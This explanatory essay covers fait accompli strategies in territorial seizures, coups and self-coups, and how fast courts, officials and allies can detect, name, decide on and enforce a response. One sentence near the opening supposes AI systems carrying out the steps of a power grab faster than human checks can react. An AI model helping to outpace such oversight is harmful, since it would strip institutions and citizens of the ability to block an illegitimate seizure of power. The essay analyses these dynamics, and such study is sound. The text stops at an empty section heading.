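# Fait accompli strategies and the reaction lag of courts, legislatures and allies

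## What a fait accompli is, and what counts as reaction lag

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a change that one party makes without asking, leaving everyone else to live with it or bear the burden of undoing it. Scholars of international relations use the term mostly for seizures of territory, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 is the usual recent example. A fait accompli can also happen within a state. A president can close a parliament, or empty a supervisory agency of its staff, before any court has heard a case about it, so the judges must rule on something already done instead of a plan. Whether the change lasts depends partly on how long soldiers, officials, courts, legislatures and foreign governments take to respond. That delay would matter a good deal more if AI systems carried out the steps of such an act faster than people can follow them.

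### The wallet

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates the fait accompli with a robbery. A criminal with a gun meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), demand the wallet and threaten to shoot (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man will not attack to get it back (a fait accompli). The fait accompli leaves the victim able to fight, and it works only if he decides not to.

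A fait accompli is a limited gain taken unilaterally, in the expectation that the loser will accept it rather than escalate. That expectation can be wrong, and Altman treats calculated risk as central to the strategy. The strategy is not rare. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), he counted 112 land grabs of this kind between 1918 and 2016.

After the grab, the victim would have to start the violence, whereas before it the criminal would have had to. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, describes this using an old phrase from the political scientist Oran Young: "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate".

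The gain must be limited, and *国際政治における既成事実化とは何か* ("What is a fait accompli in international politics?"), a research note from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (Ugaki [宇垣], 2021), gives a reason in terms of payoffs. When ordinary deterrence succeeds, nothing changes hands and both sides end at 0. After a fait accompli, the taker has to deter the loser from taking back what he lost. If the taker succeeds, he ends with $x$ and the loser with $-x$. The larger $x$ is, the more the loser cares about recovering it, and the harder he is to deter. People also tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which makes the loser harder still to deter. But the taker has already accepted the risks of acting, and the troops and money he has put in place raise the stakes of any attempt to remove him. Ugaki therefore expects that pressure short of force will seldom recover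 what was taken.

Ahmer Tarar, whose work Ugaki reviews, defines a fait accompli by its speed rather than by the limit, as a change so quick and decisive that the target cannot respond at once. Jackson's definition is looser than either of these and allows gradual versions as well as sudden ones. Altman's is the most useful for studying reaction lag, because it separates how fast the change happens from whether the other side accepts it. Iceland extended its fishing limits three times from 1958 onwards, and Ugaki classes this as a success, though Britain had years to respond. Pakistan infiltrated Kargil, in Indian-held Kashmir, in 1999, but lost the ground when India counter-attacked in force. Speed can help a fait accompli succeed, but whoever attempts one is betting on what the other side will do once it can respond.

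The term can also refer to either the strategy or its result. For Ugaki, the result exists only when both the victim and international society acquiesce. Condemnation alone does not show that they have refused to acquiesce; they must do something that gives the taker a reason to restore the earlier position. By this test, Crimea in 2014 was neither a success nor a failure, because Western states imposed sanctions, and it would become a success if the sanctions lapsed or became merely nominal. Even a settled result can be reversed. Armenia held Nagorno-Karabakh from 1992 but lost most of it to Azerbaijan in 2020. From here on, "acceptance" means a decision to live with an act, made by those who could resist or reverse it, and that decision can change.

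### Power grabs, coups and self-coups

A power grab is an attempt to gain or keep political power by escaping the legal limits on it. Coups are the best-documented kind. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. This excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions, as well as plots and rumors, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression.

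Self-coups, which are power grabs by a sitting leader against the other branches of the state, fall outside it too. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events from their list of candidates because the leader himself had carried them out. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, collected 147 self-coups for 1950–2022, and a further 90 incidents that did not fully meet the criteria. With so many borderline cases, any count depends heavily on the compiler's definition. Much of the difficulty is in telling self-coups from incumbent takeovers, in which a leader amasses power by small and more or less legal steps. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, give the example of Evo Morales in Bolivia, who got past the limit on presidential terms with the approval of the courts. They regard this as a blow to democracy but not as a self-coup, because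 the procedure was constitutional.

An executive's unilateral action can have the structure of a fait accompli even if it is not a power grab, and most such actions are not. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, argue that American presidents gain a great deal just by moving first. A president who issues an order leaves the other branches to respond. He wins by default if they cannot or do not, and any response may take years.

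Moe and Howell illustrate this with a simple model. Policies lie on a line, with the typical member of Congress toward the left, the president toward the right, and existing policy to the left of both. If Congress legislates, it moves policy to its own preferred point, and the president signs because even that is an improvement for him. If the president can act alone, he moves policy further right, to V, the point preferred by the member whose vote decides whether a veto stands. Congress would like to pull policy back, but the president would veto the bill, and the third of the members to the right of V would uphold him. He should stop there, because if he went further, two-thirds of Congress would prefer to bring policy back to V and could override him. As with the wallet, he keeps the gain because it is limited. Real presidents do not know exactly where V lies, so Moe and Howell expect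 them to choose their timing carefully and not to push too far too fast.

### Detecting, naming, deciding, enforcing

A check is any person or institution able to block, interrupt or reverse an act. Reaction lag is the time from the start of the act until a check on it takes effect. In that time, someone must notice that something is happening (detecting) and recognize what it is, such as an unlawful closure rather than a reorganization (naming). Whoever has the power to respond must settle on a response (deciding), and the response must change what people on the ground do (enforcing).

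Naming is a separate stage because people can agree on what happened and still dispute what kind of act it was. When India annexed Portuguese Goa in 1961, Portugal called it a forcible change of borders. India replied that colonial rule was itself illegal and that it had only restored the earlier position, and many Third World states agreed, as Ugaki recounts. A leader who calls his decree an emergency measure starts the same kind of argument, and the lag continues while people argue. Enforcing is the last stage and is easy to leave out of the count. A ruling that no official obeys has about as much force as a diplomatic condemnation, so the lag has not ended.

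Suppose a president sets out to close an independent audit office that only the legislature may lawfully close. Dismissing the auditors, removing the files and reassigning the budget takes 10 days. Staff and journalists need 2 days to discover what is happening, and lawyers need 3 more to establish that it is a closure and that it breaks the law. A court takes 4 days to rule, and its order takes another 3 to reach the officials doing the work and stop them. The reaction therefore takes 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 12 days, which is two days longer than the closure itself.

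Now let the court rule in 1 day instead of 4, and leave everything else alone. The total falls to 9 days, and the order arrives with a day's work still to do. In general, if the act takes $T$ days, the check arrives in time when

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{name}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{enforce}} < T.$$

In this sum, cutting a day from any of the four parts has the same effect as adding a day to $T$. A president who learned to finish in 8 days would also beat the faster court.

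The formula is too simple because it treats the act as a single thing that is either finished or not. If the files are shredded on day 6, an order on day 9 saves the office but not the files. The deadline that matters is often the first irreversible step, which may come well before $T$. The parts can also overlap, for instance when a court starts drafting while the lawyers are still arguing over what happened.

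The court that stops the closure on day 9 has interrupted it. The slower court, whose order reaches the officials on day 12, is too late to interrupt the closure and can only try to reverse it by ordering the government to rehire the auditors and rebuild the office. Blocking happens earlier than either, when a treasury official refuses a signature that the closure requires or the president drops the plan because he expects the refusal. Most of the lag then disappears because someone made the decision in advance.

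Altman similarly sorts states' responses into deterrence, defense and reversal, and advises governments facing faits accomplis to concentrate on deterrence and reversal. That seems right for a small island, which may be seized in a morning. Interruption is probably more useful against domestic faits accomplis, which often require many people to act over several days. President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024 lasted a few hours; Chin and Wright report that all 190 legislators present voted to end it.

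Reversal has no fixed deadline, which affects how to read data on coups. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the Soviet coup of 1991 failed because its leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. But if a check began to act after 12 days and then fully reversed a coup, the dataset would still count that coup as a success. A "successful" coup in these figures is therefore one that nobody interrupted within a week, and it may have been reversed later.

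### The victim and the third parties

This account is hard to apply to seizures of power, because Altman holds that a fait accompli is viable only when the aims are limited, and he classes attempts to conquer entire states as brute force. That seems to rule out regime change, since a victim who is about to lose everything has little reason to yield. A coup takes everything from the sitting executive, and a self-coup may take everything from the parliament it closes, so on a strict reading neither is a fait accompli.

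Altman gives Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as an example of brute force. It was certainly brute force toward Kuwait, because Iraq took the whole country and did not need its government to accept anything. But the invasion can also be read as a fait accompli toward third parties, who had to choose between living with the occupation and going to war to reverse it. A coalition led by the United States went to war and reversed it in 1991. On this reading, whether an act is brute force or a fait accompli depends on which other party is being considered, and the same act can be both.

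In a domestic power grab, the ousted leader or shuttered parliament is in Kuwait's position, and the officials, judges, legislators and allies who could still resist are the third parties. For each of them the loss may well be limited. A judge who goes along can hope to keep her court, and a foreign ally can hope to keep its bases and trade. In the notation above, $x$ is close to everything for the victim but fairly small for each of the others, and the taker is betting that the others will not resist. Consistent with this, Chin and Wright find that more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders succeed, and that most of the failures happen when military and party elites defect. They record only 46 such attempts since 1945, however, so the second finding rests on at most nine failures.

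The analogy has limits, and they don't all bias it in the same direction. Iraq only needed outside powers not to intervene. A leader who closes a parliament needs guards to bar the doors and clerks to process the decrees, so an official can resist simply by not acting, which demands far less than fighting a war. Altman observes that in the last century no third party fired a shot to defend the victim of an island grab. That record is probably too pessimistic a guide to how civil servants will behave.

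A leader who escapes a legal limit has other advantages over a thief who grabs a wallet and runs. The leader stays, with more power than before, and can more easily escape the next limit. An official who accepts the first step because it does her little harm may underestimate what the leader has gained. She also has to guess what her colleagues will do, because refusing is much less dangerous if they refuse too. This is why many scholars treat coups as coordination problems.

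## How states take territory without fighting for it

Altman found 112 land grabs since 1918, but only 13 cases in which a state gave up territory because another state threatened it. States seldom gain a neighbor's land by demanding it, even when they back the demand with an army. They more often seize the land and then wait to see how the neighbor responds.

### Counting land grabs

Altman classifies cases by what the challenger wanted and how it tried to get it. An attempt to conquer a whole state is brute force, and a transfer that the owner agreed to under threat is a coerced cession. An attempt to conquer a small part of a state is a land grab, which he treats as a fait accompli. He uses the size of the target as a proxy for the challenger's expectations, which are much harder to document. That seems reasonable, though it will include some states that were willing to go to war.

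The preprint of *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* has data only through 2015 and slightly lower totals of 105 land grabs and 12 coerced cessions. The published totals are the better guide to how common land grabs are, but the outcome figures come from the preprint and so cover 105 land grabs rather than the published 112.

Those 105 cases consist of 77 initial grabs and 28 counter-grabs, in which the loser immediately seized territory in response. Of the 77 initial grabs, 28 (36%) led to war; the match with the number of counter-grabs is a coincidence. The taker still held the land at the end of the dispute in 52 of the 105 cases. The National Interest, in an account of the published article, gives 84 initial grabs and the same 28 counter-grabs, for a total of 112.

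The ratio of 105 land grabs to 12 coerced cessions overstates the advantage of the fait accompli, because the land grabs include failures, while a coerced cession is by definition a success. It is fairer to compare the 52 land grabs that produced lasting gains with the 12 cessions, which still gives a ratio of more than four to one. Even this ratio may be too high, because some of the 52 were probably counter-grabs that returned land to its previous holder.

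Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, finds that challengers before 1945 often started a war and then occupied large territories, whereas today they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Seizures of such places have not become rarer, so Altman infers that states are avoiding wars rather than respecting borders. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, uses Altman's data to compare the 65 limited land grabs since 1945 with the only four attempts by one state to absorb another by force.

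Challengers also favor places whose ownership is unclear. In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman reports that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, meaning an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. A clear red line is hard to draw through such a place, and a challenger can often advance without crossing one or firing a shot.

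Altman (2026), in *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. That total covers conquest in general, so the difference from 112 does not mean that land grabs have surged. Altman argues that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, and that the motive for a grab often has less to do with the land than with image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. Altman and Lee (2022) similarly argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain which disputes escalated after 1945, and that actors more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". If they are right, a government that considers only what an island is worth to its neighbor will underestimate the risk of a seizure.

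### Why a state seizes what it could bargain for

If an island's owner and a challenger both knew that the challenger could seize the island and keep it, the owner could concede most of what the challenger would gain, and both would avoid the cost and risk of the operation. Ahmer Tarar's game-theoretic model gives two reasons why this may not happen: the owner is uncertain whether a seizure is feasible, and the challenger gains from surprise. Tarar did not test the model against historical cases.

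First, an owner may refuse to concede territory because it is uncertain whether a challenger can seize it. If an island is worth 100 to each side, and a challenger with the right forces can seize it at a loss of 10, such a challenger will settle for nothing less than 90. But suppose the owner thinks there is only a 30% chance that the challenger has those forces. Conceding means a certain loss of 90, while refusing means an average loss of $0.3 \times 100 = 30$. The owner therefore reasonably refuses, and if the challenger does have the forces, it takes the island.

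Surprise can lead to a seizure even when both sides know everything about each other's forces. Suppose an unannounced landing would succeed with probability 0.8, but the probability would fall to 0.3 once the owner had reinforced the island. With the same cost of 10, landing now is worth $0.8 \times 100 - 10 = 70$ to the challenger, and landing after the owner reinforces is worth $0.3 \times 100 - 10 = 20$. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the challenger 75, because the owner would keep 25 instead of the 20 it can expect after a surprise landing. But demanding 75 would warn the owner, which would reinforce the island and then offer little more than 20. The challenger expects this, so it lands without making a demand.

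Game theorists call this a commitment problem. The owner would like to promise 75 but will have no reason to keep the promise once the island is safe. An article in War on the Rocks likewise describes Tarar's fait accompli as the result of a commitment problem. A president can face a similar problem within a state. He might get half of what he wants by sending the legislature a bill, but the bill would alert everyone likely to oppose him.

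*Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey 2020) presents a model in which any shift in the balance of power can trigger a fait accompli, provided that the status quo is easy enough to change. An older theory holds that a rising state challenges a declining one only when it approaches parity. Hastey compares the model with China's maritime disputes, in which China seized features in the South China Sea but not in the East China Sea. Two cases from one country are a fairly weak test, but they suggest that the difficulty of seizing territory matters as well as the balance of forces.

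### When the loser accepts

Once the challenger holds the land, the owner has to escalate to get it back. *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of crisis bargaining, is a standard reference for this shift in the burden of escalation.

The owner's choice can be written as a comparison. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt to reverse the seizure succeeds, $v$ the value of what the owner would recover, and $c$ the cost of the attempt. The owner tries only if

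$$p \times v > c.$$

Suppose the island is worth 100, force would recover it with probability 0.6, and the expedition would cost 80. The expected gain of 60 is less than the cost, so the owner accepts the loss. If the island were worth 150, the expected gain would be 90 and the owner would fight. The threshold is the value $v$ at which the expected gain equals the cost, $v = c/p$, or about 133. A challenger who knew these numbers would take something worth a little less than 133 and stop there, at least until it saw a chance to take more.

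The value $v$ includes more than the land. A government may fight for a nearly worthless island because it fears further grabs elsewhere, or because its voters would not forgive it for doing nothing.

The owner's choice also depends on when it responds, because $p$ and $c$ change after the seizure. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 on the first day and 0.5 a month later, when the invaders have dug in. With $v = 100$ and $c = 80$, the owner would fight on the first day ($90 > 80$) but accept the seizure a month later ($50 < 80$). A long reaction lag can therefore lead to acceptance even if nobody's interests have changed.

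Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956. Onishi (2023), in *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* ("Compellence and coercive diplomacy as a response to faits accomplis"), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reconstructs his reasoning beforehand. Nasser expected the danger of a British attack to be greatest immediately after the nationalization and to fade as world opinion moved toward Egypt. British forces in the Mediterranean were then too small to intervene at once. He was wrong about the attack, which came about three months later, but American and Soviet pressure soon stopped it, and Egypt kept the canal.

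The challenger has a calculation of its own. Colas lists what goes into it: the chance that the grab leads to war, the chance of winning that war, and its cost. If the land is worth $x$ to the challenger, the chance of war is $q$, the chance of victory is $w$ and the cost of war is $k$, a grab is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)x + q(wx - k) > 0.$$

With $x = 40$, $w = 0.5$ and $k = 100$, a 20% chance of war gives the challenger an expected payoff of $32 - 16 = 16$, so it goes ahead. A 50% chance gives $20 - 40 = -20$, so it does not. It breaks even when the chance of war is one in three. The challenger has to estimate this chance, $q$, by guessing the owner's $p$, $v$ and $c$, and those guesses can be badly wrong.

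### Crimea and the Falklands

Russia took Crimea in less than three weeks with almost no fighting. On 27 February 2014, five days after Ukraine's parliament removed President Viktor Yanukovych, soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. Crimea held a referendum under occupation on 16 March, and Russia signed a treaty of annexation on 18 March. By Colas's tally, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles of territory, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, calls it a classic case, but an unusually large one. Most land grabs involve small islands or thinly populated borderlands.

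Western governments objected immediately but took longer to penalize Russia. President Obama signed an order authorizing sanctions on 6 March. The United States and the European Union named the first people to be sanctioned on 17 March, 18 days after the soldiers appeared and one day before the annexation treaty. The other members of the G8 suspended Russia on 24 March, the same day that Ukraine ordered its remaining troops off the peninsula. The EU did not impose broader restrictions on Russian banks, arms and oil technology until the end of July, after war had begun in eastern Ukraine and a missile had brought down a Malaysian airliner. No outside government tried to retake Crimea. Sanctions made holding the peninsula more expensive for Russia but did not improve Ukraine's chances of recovering it by force.

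Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. Britain quickly decided to respond, and the first ships of its task force sailed on 5 April. Enforcing the decision took far longer because the islands are some 8,000 miles from Britain. British troops landed on 21 May, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, 73 days after the invasion. That is about four times as long as the West took to name its first sanctions targets over Crimea. Britain still reversed the seizure, because it was prepared to fight and had a fair chance of winning.

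In Onishi's account, Argentina's leaders did not expect Britain to fight for the Falklands because they believed it had more important interests than the distant islands. The British government was cutting its navy to save money, and they thought the United States would stay neutral and restrain its ally. They made no preparations to defend the islands against a British return. American officials repeatedly warned them that Britain was getting ready to fight and would win, but this did not change their minds. Kofman remarks that the British navy may not have expected to be sent either.

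The historical odds favored Argentina when it seized the Falklands. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only this one provoked a war. The junta made its position worse after the landing. Onishi describes an original plan to expel the British garrison and officials, withdraw, place the islands under international administration and negotiate from there. But cheering crowds greeted the news at home, and the junta, which had lacked popular support, announced that Argentina would never leave. After that, a compromise could have brought the government down.

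### Threatening the taker afterwards

A government that has lost territory would rather recover it by a threat than by a war. Onishi asked how often such threats work. He examined the 104 threats made after the Second World War in political scientist Todd Sechser's dataset of 210 military threats between states from 1918 to 2001. He found ten cases in which one state had already changed the situation, apparently meant the change to last, and then faced a demand to reverse it. He counted changes other than seizures of land, such as the installation of missiles.

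| What was taken or changed | By whom | Who threatened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buraimi oasis, 1952 | Saudi Arabia | Britain | Britain retook it by force in 1955 |
| Suez Canal, 1956 | Egypt | Britain and France | Egypt kept it after an attack |
| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Soviet Union | United States | The Soviet Union removed them |
| Rann of Kutch, 1965 | Pakistan | India | Pakistan left under a ceasefire, but gained the disputed post in arbitration |
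| Straits of Tiran, 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Israel reopened them by force |
| Sinai, held from 1967 | Israel | Egypt | Israel kept it after the fighting of 1969–70 |
| Missiles in the Bekaa Valley, 1981 | Syria | Israel | Israel destroyed them in 1982 |
| Falkland Islands, 1982 | Argentina | Britain | Britain retook them by force |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq | United States | A coalition expelled Iraq in 1991 |
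| Badme, 1998 | Eritrea | Ethiopia | Ethiopia retook it by force in 1999 |

Only the threat over Cuba worked, and the United States paired it with concessions, agreeing not to invade the island and to remove its own missiles from Turkey. The other nine threats failed, and all nine led to armed clashes. In six of those cases, force then restored the earlier position.

One success in ten is well below the 33% success rate for all the post-1945 threats in the dataset, but ten cases are very few. If each of these threats had had a one-in-three chance of working, one success or none would turn up about 10% of the time. The case for a real difference therefore depends partly on Onishi's explanation, which is a good one.

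In five of the nine failures, the taker believed that the other side would not use force, and in seven it believed that it could hold its own if fighting broke out. The taker held at least one of these beliefs in every case, and had often formed it before acting. A state that expected a strong military response would probably not have attempted the fait accompli, so the states that do are disproportionately those that discount threats. They are also slow to revise their view. Nasser, for example, thought even the final British and French ultimatum was a bluff.

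This selection effect should apply to power grabs as well. A leader who expects the army or the courts to stop him will usually not begin, so they mostly confront leaders who are confident. Onishi accepts that coups may be a kind of fait accompli but leaves them out because his subject is disputes between states. A judge also differs from a foreign government in that her order may change what the leader's own subordinates do, even if the leader doesn't take it seriously.

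### Tripwires

If threats after the fact seldom work, it makes sense to try to change the challenger's estimate beforehand. A tripwire is a small force on exposed territory, too weak to hold it but certain to be involved in any attack. The challenger then has to capture or kill soldiers to take the territory, which moves the burden of escalation back to the side that wants the change. Casualties would also make the owner value a response more. If they added 50 to the island worth 100, the owner who was ready to accept its loss (with $p = 0.6$ and $c = 80$) would fight.

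Altman considers tripwires often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis, citing West Berlin as a precedent. The Western garrisons there could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack on them would have meant fighting the United States. Kofman gives two examples of cheaper deployments. Sweden has put a small force on the island of Gotland, and Russia has stationed troops on the Kuril Islands, some of which Japan claims. He thinks the first few soldiers provide most of the deterrence and reinforcements add less and less.

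Altman points out that sending tripwire troops to a disputed place can be a provocation, or even a fait accompli in itself. Japan has no troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, and he regards this as a serious weakness. But deploying them would be risky, and he expects Japan to lose the chance to do it gradually as China grows stronger. He also warns that China could occupy outposts in the Spratly Islands when severe weather forces a rival to evacuate them.

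The statistical evidence that tripwires deter is suggestive at best. According to Colas, most faits accomplis since 1990 have taken place on land without a garrison. Garrisons may deter challengers, but governments also tend to station troops on land they value, and challengers may avoid that land because its owner would fight for it anyway. A tripwire also deters only a challenger who believes that somebody will respond. Crimea and the Falklands both had garrisons when they were seized. Argentina did not believe that Britain would come back, and it easily overran the small British garrison. Ukraine had thousands of troops in Crimea, but they hardly fought.

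The nearest equivalent inside a state may be an official whom a leader must openly remove before going further. She cannot stop him alone, but her dismissal makes it harder for everyone else to treat his next step as routine.

### Large invasions under the same name

Kofman objects that American strategists now use "fait accompli" for almost any attack they fear. In his view, the term means winning without a fight against an opponent you expect "not to show up". The strategists' usual scenarios are a Russian occupation of the Baltic states and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. These would be conquests of whole states, and he sees no reason to think the attacker would expect to avoid a war. An attacker that plans to hold off the American navy while it finishes an invasion evidently expects the navy to intervene.

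Kofman thinks the mislabeling leads to poor planning. Strategists who expect an invasion focus on the military balance and want weapons to blunt the attack, but a state considering a land grab mostly judges whether anyone cares enough to fight for the place. If Russia tried a real fait accompli against NATO, he would expect it to choose somewhere like a town on the Estonian border or Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago that is demilitarized by law.

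Kofman also argued in November 2020 that attempts to conquer whole states had been exceedingly rare since the Second World War. Fifteen months later Russia sent an army toward Kyiv, so their rarity is now a weaker reason for not planning against them. His point about the term "fait accompli" still holds. The invasion was not one, because Russia was trying to bring down a government, which is not a limited gain, and Ukraine fought from the first day. Kofman's usage would also remove Kuwait from Onishi's list, leaving one successful threat in nine.

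His test also applies within a state. A leader who arrests the judges on the night he closes parliament evidently expected them to resist, so he is using brute force against them.

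## How a seizure of power comes to be accepted as fact

A government that has lost an island can decide more or less alone whether to fight for it, but an army officer who hears on the radio that his government has fallen has to guess what the other officers will do, because the outcome depends on them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh based a theory of coups on that guess in *Seizing Power* (2014). Judges face a similar choice later, when they are asked whether the new ruler's decrees are law.

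### Two officers

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (a definition quoted by Good Authority). He rejects the older views that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger or more skillful side, or a kind of election among officers, who back the side they agree with. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarizes his objections. Both sides want to rule the country, so they hold back from ruinous fighting, and the losers usually surrender or flee. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their politics had little to do with their choice. They backed the side that looked likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

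The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that Singh's formal model is the game called the battle of the sexes. Two players prefer different outcomes, but each would rather give way than have them choose differently. Suppose officers A and B each command a regiment in the capital. A prefers the government and B prefers the coup. If they take opposite sides, their soldiers fight each other and each officer gets a payoff of 0. The table lists A's payoff first.

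| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the coup | 6, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A backs the government | 0, 0 | 10, 6 |

This game has two stable outcomes: both officers back the coup, or both back the government. In either case, an officer who switched sides alone would get 0. So although A wants the government to survive, he will help overthrow it if he is sure enough that B will too.

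Let $p$ be A's estimate of the chance that B backs the coup. Joining the coup is worth $6p$ to A on average, and staying loyal is worth $10(1-p)$, so he joins if

$$6p > 10(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.625.$$

At $p = 0.5$, A expects a payoff of 3 from joining and 5 from staying loyal, so he stays loyal. If a radio announcement raises $p$ to 0.7, joining is worth 4.2 and loyalty 3, so he joins, even though neither his opinion of the government nor the number of tanks on each side has changed. B, who likes the coup, will join if he thinks A is more than 37.5% likely to join.

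Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already succeeded. According to Sutton (2016), Singh calls this "making a fact" in *Seizing Power*. Singh told WNYC in 2016 that plotters' claims to be in control are usually premature and are meant to create self-fulfilling expectations. This is an unusual kind of fait accompli, because a junta on its first night often claims control that it will have only if people believe the claim. Russia's soldiers, by contrast, already held the Crimean parliament when the world found out about it.

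Officers also need to know what the others have heard. Suppose someone tells A privately that the coup is winning. A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has heard the same news. He expects B to join for certain if he has heard it, but with a probability of only 20% if he hasn't. A's estimate of the probability that B joins is then $p = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, and A stays loyal. The same news on national television would persuade A to join, because he would know that B had seen it too. Singh made this distinction in the interview when he said that Twitter is good at spreading information, but only privately.

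### Which plotters succeed

If Singh is right, generals should succeed more often than colonels, because other officers will more readily believe a general who claims to speak for the army. He collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) gives Singh's success rates by rank: almost 70% for attempts led by generals, just over 40% for those led by majors and colonels, and less than 30% for those led by junior officers or enlisted men.

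Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found an even wider gap in 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. They sorted plotters by political position instead of rank. Officers who belonged to the ruling elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and all other officers in 29%. The two ways of sorting often give different results. Nasser, for example, was a colonel when he moved against General Naguib in Egypt in 1954, but he sat on the ruling junta, so Albrecht and his coauthors count him as an insider.

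Sutton objects that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. Hard power is probably only part of the explanation, because the majors and colonels in Singh's middle group are the officers who directly command fighting units. A general can use those units only if the colonels pass on his orders, and they are more likely to do so if they expect their colleagues to obey too.

A selection problem is harder to dismiss. Plotters choose when to move, and Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that success rates therefore reflect the plotters' balance of risk and reward. In a simple version of the argument, a plotter who would gain $G$ from success and lose $L$ from failure moves once his chance of success exceeds $L/(G+L)$. If $G$ and $L$ are equal, this threshold is 50%, close to the overall success rate. A general in a comfortable post might have three times as much to lose as to gain,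 so he would wait for a 75% chance of success. Generals might then succeed more often because they wait for better chances, even if nobody found them more credible.

Singh's other statistical finding is that coups are more likely to succeed in countries where earlier coups succeeded. He takes this as further evidence that expectations matter, but The Strategy Bridge replies that a respected new leader might easily escape his predecessors' record. The statistics are consistent with Singh's theory but also with other explanations, so much of his argument rests on his case studies. Orbach complains that seven of the eight come from Ghana. At least one of those seven fits the theory awkwardly. In 1967 a group of Ghanaian plotters created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-ranking officers then arrested them.

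### Moscow, August 1991

The remaining case, the Soviet coup of August 1991, would be hard to explain with a theory of coups as battles. The plotters had the support of the top of the Soviet military but lost within three days.

On the morning of 19 August 1991, Soviet television alternated *Swan Lake* with an announcement that a State Emergency Committee had taken over from Mikhail Gorbachev, who was supposedly ill. The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1991 a Coup Was Attempted in Moscow* (2019) lists the committee's members as the vice president, Gennady Yanayev, and seven other conservative Communists. The announcement presented the transfer of power as already complete and gave an innocent reason for it.

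When Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964, the public learned of it only after the new leaders had sidelined his supporters and replaced the palace guards. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, contrast this with the August 1991 coup attempt, when the media were free enough for protests to begin the same evening. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic within the Soviet Union, went to the Russian parliament building and climbed onto a tank to rally his supporters, and CNN filmed him (*The August Coup*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). About 50,000 Muscovites eventually gathered there, but most Russians did nothing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later*.

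In Singh's account, as Orbach relays it, the committee had far more force than Yeltsin did. Yeltsin's side compensated with a misinformation campaign that portrayed the committee as decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Some of the opposition was real and visible. Euronews' *30 years since the failed August coup* (2021) reports that 1,000 armed police cadets came to defend Yeltsin's headquarters. The committee's members became almost certain that their troops would not obey them and called off the assault on the White House at the last moment. They had given up by 21 August.

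Viktor Baranets, a Defense Ministry spokesman at the time, later told the Monitor that the army hated Yeltsin and failed to support the committee only because it feared civil war. His account resembles A and B's problem, since officers who preferred the coup stayed out because they could not count on everyone else to join. But he was speaking 20 years later, and part of what happened has a simpler explanation. Soldiers and elite KGB units refused to fire on the crowd, and they might have refused whatever they thought their colleagues would do.

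Singh thinks that street protests seldom stop a coup unless they influence officers. Boleslavsky and colleagues give them a larger role, in a model where citizens have a coordination problem of their own. Let $\theta$ be the share of citizens who must protest to undo the coup, $g$ the gain a protester expects from restoring the old leader, and $c$ the cost of protesting, which is nearly the same for everyone. The coup collapses if

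$$c < (1-\theta)\,g.$$

With $\theta = 0.4$ and $g = 0.5$, protest succeeds only if its cost is below 0.3. If good news about the ousted leader raised $g$ to 0.8, that limit would rise to 0.48. A ruler who fears his own generals may therefore gain from a partly free press, even though it also helps people who want to protest against him. There is always another equilibrium, in which nobody protests because nobody expects anyone else to.

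### Turkey, July 2016

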